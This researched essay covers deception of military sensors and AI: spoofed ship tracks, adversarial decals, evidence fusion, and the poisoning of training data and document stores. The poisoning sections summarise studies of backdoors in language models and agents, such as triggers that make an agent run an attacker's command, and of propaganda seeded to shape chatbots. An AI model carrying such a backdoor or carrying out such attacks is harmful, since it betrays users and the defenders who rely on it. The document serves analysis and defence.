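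Bergman told Bateman that false positions can arise in several ways. A faulty transmitter may flip its coordinates and put a ship in the Himalayas, an error anyone can spot. A ship may broadcast a false position because its receiver picked up a spoofed signal. Or someone may invent the whole voyage and insert it into the data from a receiver on shore. The warship tracks fitted the last pattern, because the false messages appeared only in data from shore stations, while satellites picked up the ships' real positions. Todd Humphreys of the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory said it is "easy to gin up a fake AIS signal" in a warship's name.

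Nobody has publicly proved who made the tracks, or why. RUSI's *The UK and Russia as Aggressor and Defender* attributed the Defender track to Russia and speculated that the motive was mischief or an attempt to build up evidence of hostile intent. A Danish naval analyst read it as a warning to the crews. The navies knew where their own ships were, so the tracks were better suited to misleading the public or a third country than the British or Dutch commands. The tracks show that someone can fabricate a provocation with few resources, but there is no sign that any force fired because of them.

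A ship can also deceive by going silent. CSIS's *What the Bella-1 Teaches Us About Targeting Shadow Fleets* followed a sanctioned tanker through 2025 as it switched off its transmitter at least 17 times in and around Iranian waters. The tanker later reappeared near the Azores with a new name and identification number. The gaps in its signal and its slow meetings with other ships suggested illegal oil transfers, but according to the paper, only satellite images could confirm them.

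### Printed patterns that mislead image models

An image model scores a picture by its resemblance to labelled training examples, so an attacker who can study the model, or one like it, can search for a printed pattern that lowers the "vehicle" score. Such adversarial inputs leave the model unchanged, unlike attacks on its training data. A person looking at the photograph would still see a car with an odd sticker on its roof, so a human check can expose them, as can a picture from another angle or a radar echo.

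The attack works far better on a computer than outdoors. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed a decal using only colours that their printer could reproduce. They tested it on two die-cast model vehicles, taking 24 pairs of photographs from almost directly above, one with the decal and one without, at distances scaled to match a drone's altitude. In the 21 pairs within the simulated altitude range, the decal never hid a vehicle from the detector.

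Shrestha and his colleagues had no successes in 21 attempts and calculated with 95 percent confidence that the true success rate was below 13.3 percent. This bound treats the attempts as independent, but the photographs came from only seven camera poses. If all the photographs from one pose succeed or fail together, the bound rises to about 35 percent. One decal did work in a closer view outside the simulated range. The researchers warn that close-range tests on models cannot establish what would happen to a full-size vehicle filmed from the air.

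Their simulations suggest that height protects the defender because fine detail blurs with distance. Against a model that labels every pixel of an image, the decal's success rate in near-overhead views fell from 69 percent at 19–30 metres to 4 percent at 50–63 metres. Across all heights, it fell from 29 percent when the camera looked almost straight down to zero when the camera was tilted more than 60 degrees. The simulations also exposed a flaw in how researchers often report these attacks. Against models that draw boxes around vehicles, the decal never did more than 2.6 percentage points better than a comparison decal of the same size, so much of its apparent success came from covering part of the vehicle with anything at all.

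*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) describes an earlier outdoor test whose results looked more threatening. Researchers put printed patterns on or beside three real cars and filmed them from above. On average, the patterns cut the detector's confidence by between 25 and 80 percent, depending on the car, the light and the placement. A roof pattern on the white car cut confidence by 80 percent in a shaded side street but by only 25 percent in a sunny car park. The detector may still find a car at lower confidence, depending on where the operator sets the threshold.

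In the 2021 computer tests, patterns laid on the ground beside a car worked better than patterns on its roof, but outdoors the roof patterns worked better. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, suggest that this is because a roof pattern moves with the car, whereas a ground pattern depends on exact alignment that shadows, changes of viewpoint and small placement errors disturb. Their table of outdoor results repeats the 2021 figures, so it is not a second field test. Shrestha and colleagues nevertheless cite it as independent support for a gap between digital and physical results.

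An attack can look almost perfect under laboratory conditions. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), researchers projected camouflage onto 3D-printed scenes in near-darkness and defeated the detector in every sample. In the simulations for *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), painted vehicles were easier to detect from low angles, where the camera could see unpainted parts such as the tyres. A rival hiding a column from drones would have to predict the drones' height and angle, the light and the detection model, so netting and plywood are probably more dependable for now.

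### How fusion weighs evidence

Fusion software has to decide how much a second report should add to the first. The standard answer comes from Bayes' theorem. Start with the odds that a hypothesis is true before any report arrives, and multiply them by a likelihood ratio for each report:

posterior odds = prior odds × L₁ × L₂

L₁ and L₂ are the likelihood ratios of the two reports. Each is the probability of getting that report if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the hypothesis is false. A report with a ratio of 1 gives no evidence about the hypothesis, because it is equally likely whether the hypothesis is true or false.

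Suppose an area has one missile launcher for every 100 other vehicles, so the prior odds are 1:100. A source reports "launcher" for 80 percent of real launchers and 4 percent of other vehicles, which gives a likelihood ratio of 20. If two such sources are independent and both report "launcher" for the same vehicle, the posterior odds are 1/100 × 20 × 20, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80 percent.

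Counting vehicles gives the same result. Among 100 launchers and 10,000 other vehicles, the first source flags 80 launchers and 400 others. The second source then flags 80 percent of those launchers and 4 percent of those others, which leaves 64 launchers and 16 false alarms, so four out of five vehicles flagged by both sources are launchers.

Now suppose both reports rest on one feed, for instance because two headquarters ran the same software on the same image. The second report repeats the first whether or not a launcher is there, so its true ratio is 1. All 80 launchers and 400 other vehicles stay on the list, and the probability is 80/480, or 17 percent. Software that treats the reports as independent will still display 80 percent.

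Partial copying does much of the same damage. Let c be the chance that the second source simply repeats the first instead of making its own judgement. Its ratio, once the first source has reported a launcher, is then

L₂ = (c + 0.8(1 − c)) / (c + 0.04(1 − c))

| Chance that the second report is a copy (c) | True value of L₂ | Probability of a launcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 6.0 | 55% |
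| 0.5 | 1.7 | 26% |
| 1 | 1 | 17% |

If there is a one-in-ten chance that the second report copies the first, it raises the probability from 17 percent to 55 percent, instead of the 80 percent it would reach if the reports were independent. Nobody can tell which row of the table applies without a record of where the reports came from.

### Why a shared source is the best target

Suppose a rival wants three sources to report an attack that is not happening and has an even chance of fooling any one of them. If the sources are independent, it fools all three one time in eight. If all three depend on one feed, it succeeds half the time with a single operation. Success also has a larger effect on the estimate than it should, because software that wrongly assumes independence multiplies the 1:100 prior odds by 20 three times and reports a probability of almost 99 percent, when the evidence justifies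 only 17 percent.

A shared feed can also hide real launchers. When a source that usually finds launchers reports nothing, the odds that one is present fall by a factor of about 5. When three independent sources report nothing, the odds fall by a factor of about 110. But if all three report nothing because they rely on the same jammed feed, their silence may carry no information, and a system that treats them as independent will declare the area clear.

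The possibility of deliberate deception also limits how strong the evidence from any source can be. Let d be the probability that, when there is no attack, the rival is feeding signs of one into the shared source. The reports will then show an attack with probability at least d when none is under way, so their combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/d. If d is 1 in 50, the ratio cannot exceed 50, however many screens agree. With prior odds of 1:100, the probability of an attack cannot rise above one in three. Sharper cameras and better models do not raise this limit, but it can be raised by adding a source that the rival would have to deceive separately.

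Satellite navigation is a shared source of this kind. If someone spoofs a ship's receiver, the ship's chart display, its AIS broadcast and the map at a shore station can all show the same false position, because all three rely on the same measurement. Armies have the same dependence on a larger scale. Paul Tedman, a former head of UK Space Command, told the parliamentary hearing that 3,000 systems in an army brigade rely on space. The National took these to include communications, missile targeting, logistics and navigation. Tedman added that soldiers would always be ready to fight without space, but not efficiently.

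Other shared sources of error are less visible. Two satellites with separate electronics and ground stations will still both register a well-made decoy as real, because they are observing the same false object. Two drones that run the same image model may misread the same printed pattern. Sources are independent for this purpose if a trick that fools one is unlikely to fool the other, which cannot be established by counting sensors. Designers of nuclear warning systems, discussed below, have tried to achieve this independence by using sensors that detect different physical effects.

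### Whether more sensors make deception harder

The incidents already described illustrate the case for adding sensors. A webcam showed that the reported voyage to Sevastopol was false. Data from satellite receivers contradicted the false warship tracks from shore stations. In each case, the people who made the false data controlled one channel, and someone checked it against another channel outside their control.

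Reifschneider tried to measure this advantage for a port under threat from disguised boats. He first tested printed patterns on images of hostile boats. The patterns hid a boat from the camera in up to 29 percent of attempts but did not make it look like a harmless one in any of 420 configurations. A simple comparison with radar catches a hidden boat, because the radar shows a track with no matching camera detection, but it misses a boat disguised as a yacht, because both sensors report a vessel.

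He therefore added checks on whether a boat moves as its apparent type normally does. He tested them on recorded approaches by harmless vessels, replacing the final part of each track with a simulated attack. When boats that looked recreational ran straight at the port from within four nautical miles, at 15 to 20 knots, a limit on closing speed (how fast a boat nears the port) flagged 94 to 95 percent of them. A limit on speed alone flagged only 12 percent, because 15 knots is an ordinary speed for a pleasure boat. An attacker could stay below the closing-speed limit, but would need at least 31 minutes to cover the last six miles.

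Together, the checks also flagged 12.3 percent of harmless recreational boats, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 8 in the formula. If one recreational boat in a thousand is hostile, a flagged boat still has less than a 1 percent chance of being an attacker. That may justify sending a patrol boat but hardly opening fire. An attacker who turned toward the port late could cut the warning to about a minute. Reifschneider also assumed that the attacker cannot falsify the radar track and that the software always matches it to the right boat in the camera image. He used AIS tracks in place of radar data.

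The opposing argument is that fusion spreads the effects of a single deception more widely. Jacob Simpson, writing in the Australian military journal The Forge in 2020, described a future system in which separate models process images, text and signals, another combines their outputs, and others predict the enemy's plans and recommend a response. In such a system, an error at one stage passes to every later stage. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) makes a similar argument about copies of a model. In March 2003 a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft, killing its crew of two, and the article argues that a comparable fault today would recur at every post running the same model. Both articles reason from how such systems work and report no tests of them.

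Reifschneider's survey of earlier research gives this argument some experimental support. It cites studies in which an attacker who controlled one sensor made a fused system fail even though the other sensors were correct. It also describes vessel-monitoring methods that compare a ship's movements with its declared type but take both from the same AIS message. An attacker who controls the transmitter controls both, so the comparison does not add a second source.

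The launcher example shows how a repeated error can mask a correct reading. Suppose that two reports from one feed indicate a launcher, while a third, from an independent sensor observing the same vehicle, correctly indicates none. Software that treats all three reports as independent puts the probability of a launcher at 45 percent. Software that detects the copy puts it at 4 percent. If the screen shows only one fused symbol, the officer cannot see that the sources disagreed.

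Adding sensors makes deception harder when each new sensor provides a measurement that the rival must falsify separately and the system keeps disagreements between sensors visible. It makes deception easier when the new feeds depend on the same navigation signal, image or model. The published number of data sources is not enough to determine which case applies to a given system. For example, the 150 or more sources that Palantir advertises for Maven could provide a great deal of independent evidence or much less, depending on how many rely on satellite navigation or repeat one another's reports.

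Simpson also claims that a single successful deception might permanently damage a force's trust in its own system. The limit on the likelihood ratio shows how this could happen. Suppose commanders discover one false attack and raise their estimate of d from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5. The same reports can now contribute a ratio of at most 5, so with prior odds of 1:100 the probability of an attack can no longer exceed 5 percent. Commanders would then struggle to tell a genuine warning from another deception. The effect shrinks in a crisis, when commanders already think an attack is likely. From even odds, the same reports could still raise the probability to 83 percent. Even so, a rival might gain from a discovered deception if it makes the defender slower to believe the next report.

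## Poisoned training data and reference stores

Poisoning happens before the day of the attack, often while engineers are still assembling the data for an AI system, whereas a decoy or a false navigation signal has to work on the day itself. By the time a crisis begins, the false records may sit unnoticed among millions of others, or only their effect on the model may remain.

### Where false material enters

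A language model starts with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, most of it copied from the public web. An image model learns from photographs paired with *labels*, the answers that human annotators attach to them. Developers then *fine-tune* a model on a smaller set of examples chosen to teach it a particular task. Many language models also use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software finds the passages in a *document store* that best match a user's question and gives them to the model, which writes its answer from them.

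An attacker needs different access to reach each of these, and the defender faces a different repair.

| Where the false material goes | Who could put it there | How the defender removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Anyone who can publish on the web | Filter the text and perhaps train the model again from scratch |
| Labels | An annotator, or someone who can alter the annotator's files | Relabel the examples and retrain |
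| Fine-tuning examples | A contractor or employee who writes or collects them | Repeat the fine-tuning from an earlier, clean copy of the model |
| Document store | Anyone whose documents the store takes in | Delete the document |

If an annotator tags a missile launcher as a fuel truck, the model learns the wrong answer from a genuine photograph.

### Lower accuracy and hidden triggers

Some poisoning makes a model worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured this by corrupting a controlled share of a model's training text. The model's predictions of clean text worsened as that share grew, roughly following a power law. This damage exposes the attack because developers routinely test a model on examples whose answers they know.

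A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, such as a phrase in a report or a mark painted on a vehicle. The model then produces the output the attacker chose.

Ordinary accuracy tests miss backdoors because the test data rarely contain the trigger. An image model might label 95 percent of vehicles correctly but misread every vehicle with a certain marking. If that marking appears in one image in 10,000, a test of 2,000 images has an 82 percent chance of not including it. If one marked vehicle does appear, the testers see about 101 errors instead of 100. A test of a million images would include about 100 marked vehicles, but they would lower the overall score by only a hundredth of a percentage point. To find the fault, the testers would have to group the errors by marking, but only the attacker knows which marking matters.

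In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in language models and then ran standard tests of general ability. Their largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent, compared with 58.3 percent for an unpoisoned model of the same size.

A backdoor is a problem for deterrence because the attacker knows about it and the defender does not. In the earlier worked example, a sound pipeline gave the defender a 0.77 chance of responding effectively, and deterrence required 0.625. If a working backdoor would blind the pipeline completely, the rival is no longer deterred once it believes the backdoor has more than about a 19 percent chance of working. The defender would still measure 0.77 in its own tests. But the rival can hardly test the backdoor on the defender's system without risking exposure, so its confidence depends on how reliably backdoors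 survive in general.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

Researchers long assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of a model's training data, such as 0.1 percent. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. At 0.1 percent, an attacker targeting a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words and fragments of words) would need 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment that challenged this assumption.

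*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) describes that experiment, run by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and academic partners. The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the text and repeated every combination three times, producing 72 models.

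Souly and colleagues tested a simple attack, in which poisoned documents train a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned documents.

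The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers trained an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

Souly and colleagues did not show that an outsider could get 250 documents into a real developer's training set, or test whether the pretraining backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment with a model that switched from English to German when its input contained a trigger, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The pretraining backdoor produced gibberish, which any user would notice. A rival would have more use for a model that quietly left one type of vehicle out of a summary, but the study did not establish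 whether more complex behaviour needs more documents.

### What the 2026 experiments add

Hu and colleagues planted a more harmful behaviour, running a command chosen by the attacker, and followed it through the whole of training. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn each into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. When 0.1 percent of the pretraining text was poisoned and the trigger was ordinary text that the user's own request would contain, the largest agent issued the attacker's command on 92.7 percent of test prompts and the smallest on 13.1 percent. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued it.

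In the 92.7 percent figure, a prompt counts as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. That measure suits an attacker who needs only one success among many users, but it overstates the chance that the backdoor would work on a single occasion, such as the first hour of an invasion. The result also required roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number in the 2025 study, and a rare trigger that the attacker would have to insert, the agent issued the command on only 1.4 percent of prompts. The 2025 study's figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple behaviour measured before later training, and it cannot be assumed to hold for other backdoors.

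Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined how planted text would reach a training set in the first place. They considered comments posted under web pages and multiplied the chances of passing each stage:

0.034 (the page has comments) × 0.719 (the comment survives text extraction) × 0.055 (the page passes the filters) ≈ 0.0013

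At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final set would have to post on about 190,000 pages. Automated posting makes this conceivable, but the attacker may need even more pages, because Graf and colleagues only simulated the comments, and bot protections on live sites might have stopped many of them. They also used the filters of only one openly published training set.

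They then trained models on data that included text favouring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1 percent of the text raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced this increase to 2.6 points, while the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect.

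Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor, while Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the bias. A likely reason is that ordinary fine-tuning data contains many conversations that can weaken a general preference, but almost nothing that affects the response to one specific trigger. The studies also used different fine-tuning methods and measures of success, and all these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. If the first explanation is right, an armed force can expect later training to reduce propaganda in a model more reliably than it removes a targeted backdoor.

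Filters have similar limits. Some developers use software to rewrite web text before training, but Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish while preserving about two-thirds of planted false claims. The most effective poison that Hu and colleagues tested read like ordinary prose, which gives a filter little to detect. They consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before it carries them out. Such a check could stop a suspicious command, but it would miss a false sentence in an intelligence summary because the sentence triggers no action for software to block.

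### Poisoned document stores

A document store is an easier target because the attacker does not have to change the model. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) tested an attack on a store of 2,681,468 clean texts. The researchers picked a false answer for each question in a set and added five texts per question to the store. The system gave the false answer to 97 percent of the questions.

A large store offers little protection because the search software gives the model only the passages that best match the question. A few passages written to fit one question can outrank millions of others. The researchers found that neither rewording the text nor flagging passages with unusual wording was an adequate defence. *RevPRAG* (2024) proposed looking for signs of poisoning in the model's internal activity while it answers. These tests used models that are now old, so the 97 percent may not hold for current ones.

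The attacker must know the question in advance, which is hard when the target is the general public but easier when it is an intelligence staff. A rival can guess that analysts will ask what a particular compound contains or where a particular brigade is based. But if the system lists the passages behind each answer, an analyst can trace a false statement to its source and delete that passage the same day, which no one can do with a false fact learned in pretraining.

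A reference store that collects foreign news for good reasons can also bias a model's answers, even if nobody has broken into it. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, gave models articles from state media while asking about territorial disputes. The answers shifted toward the claims of the country that had published the articles, most strongly when the articles were written in English for foreign readers.

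### Web content aimed at language models

The best-known suspected attempt to influence models by publishing large amounts of material is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network copies its stories from Russian state media and sympathetic influencers rather than writing its own. Researchers who studied the network coined the term "LLM grooming" for such attempts to influence models, and argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* that the network may aim to make chatbots repeat propaganda.

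In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked leading chatbots about false stories from a Russian fake news network. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33.5 percent of answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2 percent and gave no clear verdict in the rest, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. The article also reports that the network had 150 domains and had published about 3.6 million articles.

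*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a later audit, found that chatbots supported false claims much less often. Researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots in April 2025, and only 21 of the 416 answers (5 percent) supported a false claim. In another count, 34 answers cited a Pravda site, four of them to support a false claim. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full list of prompts, choosing obscure ones, and mixing claims the chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as false. The last criticism is hard to reconcile with NewsGuard's reported figures, which list the two separately.

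The audit's more useful finding is that the citations came almost entirely in response to narrow questions about details that reputable outlets had not covered. The researchers call such gaps data voids and argue that they, rather than deliberate grooming, explain the results. But the two explanations are compatible, since a network that publishes millions of articles will fill some voids whether or not it plans to. Because the chatbots could search the web as they answered, neither study shows that the false stories had entered any chatbot's training data.

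The evidence is firmer for the slower influence of state media. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, traced Chinese state-coordinated media into open training sets and found that commercial models answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Their comparison across countries is only correlational. Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 0.19 percent of English web pages in a 2025 training set, but 7.8 percent of Belarusian pages and 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages in a multilingual one. An intelligence service that uses a model to read a less common language may be relying on a small body of text, a good part of it written by one government.

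Some developers now exclude such material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing blacklisted domains from a model's training text, including the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions. A blacklist catches known publishers but misses copies of their stories on unlisted sites.

### Rare and secret military data

None of these studies or the press reports cited here on the Pentagon's AI programmes documents a confirmed poisoning of a fielded military AI system. Jennifer Swanson, then the US Army's software acquisition chief, said in 2024, "I don't think our data is poisoned now", in Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*. The lack of a public case is weak evidence of safety, because ordinary tests miss backdoors and an armed force that found one would have good reason to keep it secret.

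Swanson worried less about chatbots than about the algorithms that inform battlefield decisions. Those algorithms have to recognise things that seldom appear in any data set, and the rarer the object, the fewer labels an attacker needs to corrupt. If a collection of a million labelled vehicle images includes only 200 of a new launcher, an annotator who mislabels 50 of them corrupts a quarter of the launcher images but only 0.005 percent of the collection. An inspector who rechecks a random 1 percent of all labels has about a 60 percent chance of missing all 50. Rechecking the 200 launcher images would take far less work and find them all, so the inspector should sample by type of object rather than from the whole collection.

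Real war supplies few training examples, so developers fill the gap with peacetime images and simulations. Many pictures of a rival's newest weapons come from parades and exercises, where the rival decides what outsiders see and can therefore shape a training set without breaking into a computer system. Text has the same weakness. In the first days of a war, there may be almost no reliable text about a newly formed unit, and the audited chatbots fell back on Pravda sites in this kind of data void.

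An adversary could also poison data through the people who prepare it. Souly and colleagues note that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary might infiltrate, though they add that researchers have studied the practicality of this less than that of poisoning the web. Labelling contracts create the same exposure, since an annotator can alter the examples without access to the finished weapon or command system.

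Military systems such as Maven also mix open and classified sources. If an analyst's report draws on a planted web page and the store holds both, the model may count the same source twice. The report's classification marking makes it harder to recognise that the report repeats the web page.

### Whether isolation protects the data

Swanson's remedy was to train language models on trusted, verified military data inside a secure, firewalled environment. This would exclude the largest group of potential poisoners, everyone who can post on the web. Isolation can also disable some backdoors already in place. The command that Hu and colleagues planted fetched a program from the attacker's server, which would fail on a network with no route to the internet. But a backdoor that changes a label or an answer works without a connection. The attacker does not always need to send the trigger either, because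 the more effective trigger in Hu and colleagues' experiment was text that the target's own files might contain.

Isolating a model on a classified network does not undo what it learned in earlier training. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run their commercial models on its classified networks (DefenseScoop, 2026). The Pentagon has also planned to let companies train models on classified data in accredited data centres, with access limited to cleared staff, according to The Decoder. Training on clean classified data might weaken a backdoor learned from the web, but the agents in Hu and colleagues' study kept their backdoors through three stages of clean training.

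Secrecy also reduces the number of people who might notice a problem. Outside researchers questioned chatbots and found that they repeated Pravda stories, but those researchers cannot question a model on a classified network. If each reviewer independently had a 10 percent chance of spotting a planted example, the chance that at least one would find it would be 27 percent with three reviewers and more than 99 percent with 50.

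Isolation reduces scrutiny most for labels, fine-tuning examples and reference documents, which are few enough for people to check, and least for pretraining text, such as the web text behind a commercial model, which is too large for anyone to read whether it is public or secret. Isolation therefore protects the small sets from outsiders but makes an insider's changes to them harder to find. An armed force can recover some of the lost scrutiny by having cleared staff from another office read these sets in full, which is feasible for 200 launcher images.

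## Errors added by AI summaries and accepted by their users

An AI system can also turn accurate data into false intelligence without being attacked. Checks on the stored data miss these errors because the data are correct.

### How accurate inputs produce a false report

A language model writes its answer by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, given the question, the documents it has received and the words already written. Sentences produced this way read well and fit the question, but the procedure does not check whether they are true. Developers train models to stay close to their sources, which makes unsupported claims rarer but does not eliminate them.

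In a hypothetical case, a cargo ship's manifest lists vacuum pumps, which both food factories and uranium enrichment plants use. An intercepted call names the buyer, and an old press article links a company with a similar name to a weapons programme. A model summarising these records may join unrelated facts by treating the two companies as one. It may drop the caveat that the caller was repeating a rumour. Or it may add a conclusion that appears in none of the records, such as that the pumps are centrifuge parts.

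Dropping caveats is more misleading when a conclusion depends on several uncertain claims. Suppose an analyst estimates a 70 percent chance that the two companies are the same. If they are, there is a 60 percent chance that the pumps suit enrichment, and if they do, a 50 percent chance that they are going to a weapons programme. The chance that all three claims are true is 21 percent. A summary that omits the caveats presents this unlikely conclusion as fact.

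US intelligence officials knew about this weakness before the current expansion. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA system that writes annotated summaries of open-source material. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, thought such models should be treated as a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but prone to making things up. Annotations let readers trace a sentence to its source, but only if readers follow them and whoever writes the next document in the chain keeps them.

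Readers are less likely to check an AI summary for errors when it has the standard format of an intelligence report. US analytic standards require analysts to describe the quality of their sources and to separate evidence from judgement, so readers reasonably take the format as a sign that someone has done that work. A chatbot can reproduce the format even when nobody has done the work.

### The Chinese ship

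CNN reported the best-known case of this kind on 18 September 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

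The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command. Ynetnews, relaying CNN's account, says the analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to help write up this conclusion in the usual format for intelligence reports, and sent it out.

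The result was formatted like any other report, and commanders treated it as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. Officials examined the intelligence more closely only shortly before the operation was due to begin. They stopped the boarding after finding that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

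All of this comes from anonymous sources, and some details have fewer sources than others. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* gives the clearest count of those sources.

| Claim | CNN's anonymous sources for it |
|---|---|
| The military moved to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Military aircraft were already airborne | Two |
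| The report was "entirely false" | One |
| Similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community | One |

Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, gave no immediate reply either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). There is therefore no official account to compare with CNN's. None of the published versions alleges that China or anyone else tampered with the data, which distinguishes the case from the deceptions and poisoning attacks described above. It also differs from the strike on the school in Minab, which sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed on people.

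Since CNN could not identify the cargo, nobody outside the government can tell which kind of error the chatbot made. It may have misread an ambiguous item on the manifest or combined the manifest with an unrelated intercept. The reason for the late check is also unclear. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that no information is available on which verification procedures, if any, the military applied before the report reached the people preparing the operation. A routine review before any boarding would probably catch the next such error too, but if the check happened only because one officer was suspicious, the outcome owed a good deal to luck.

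False alarms are more likely to be discovered than false reassurances. A plan to board a Chinese ship draws attention from lawyers, commanders and aircrew, any of whom may ask for the evidence. If the chatbot had described real weapons components as farm machinery, nobody would have launched an aircraft or reopened the file. Known cases will therefore tend to be false alarms, even if false reassurances are just as common. In the deterrence model, false alarms raise m (the risk of a mistaken strike) and false reassurances lower q (the chance of an effective response).

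The episode also gives China some evidence about m. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, cited Shen Yi of Fudan University, who warned of the risks of putting speed before verification. The article presented the incident as a reason to work with Washington on AI safety. It was not an official statement, and it does not establish that Beijing now expects more American mistakes.

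The conditions that produced the report are widespread. The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, had more than 1.3 million users within five months, according to TechRadar, and they entered tens of millions of prompts. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* quotes Secretary Hegseth promoting the platform as a tool to "conduct deep research" and "format documents". The analyst used AI for both tasks, though nobody has established that the tool was GenAI.mil. If users accepted one false claim per 10,000 prompts, ten million prompts would lead to 1,000 accepted errors. Most would be harmless, but a few might be dangerous, such as an error about a ship.

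### How one claim comes to look like several

Circular reporting occurs when a claim passes through several documents and returns to its starting point looking like independent confirmation. Suppose an analyst files a report that a ship is carrying centrifuge parts. An analyst at another headquarters asks a chatbot about the same ship, and the chatbot retrieves that report and summarizes it. When the first analyst looks for corroboration, he or she finds the summary, which comes from a different office and is worded differently. The summary adds no evidence because it is based on the first report.

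Circular reporting is much older than AI, but an editor comparing two reports might once have spotted a copied paragraph. A language model rewrites whatever it retrieves, so its copy repeats the original's claim but few of its sentences, and the editor loses that clue. Chatbots also make copies faster than people do, and when AI-written reports are added to a document store, they become sources for later answers.

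Checking one chatbot's answer with another may not help. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which users of similar AI systems lose the variety of viewpoints needed to notice a surprise or a deception. A former senior US official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. Two offices with differently named systems may therefore be using closely related models, which could misread the same manifest in the same way.

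Press coverage of the ship is a small public example of how claims change when they are copied. At least ten outlets carried the story, all relying on CNN. CNN described the suspected cargo as components of a weapons program, but TechRadar changed this to "nuclear arms on board" in its headline. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says that the analyst gave the chatbot the mixture of classified and open material, while most other accounts say the chatbot combined them itself. The difference would matter to an investigator because it determines whether the analyst or the software chose the evidence.

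The number of witnesses also changed. Israel National News attributes both "entirely false" and "almost started a war" to the same person, but The Indian Express and TechRadar attribute them to two people. A reader of the two-person versions would think CNN had two sources for the seriousness of the error when it may have had one. Reporters made these changes within days, working from a single public text.

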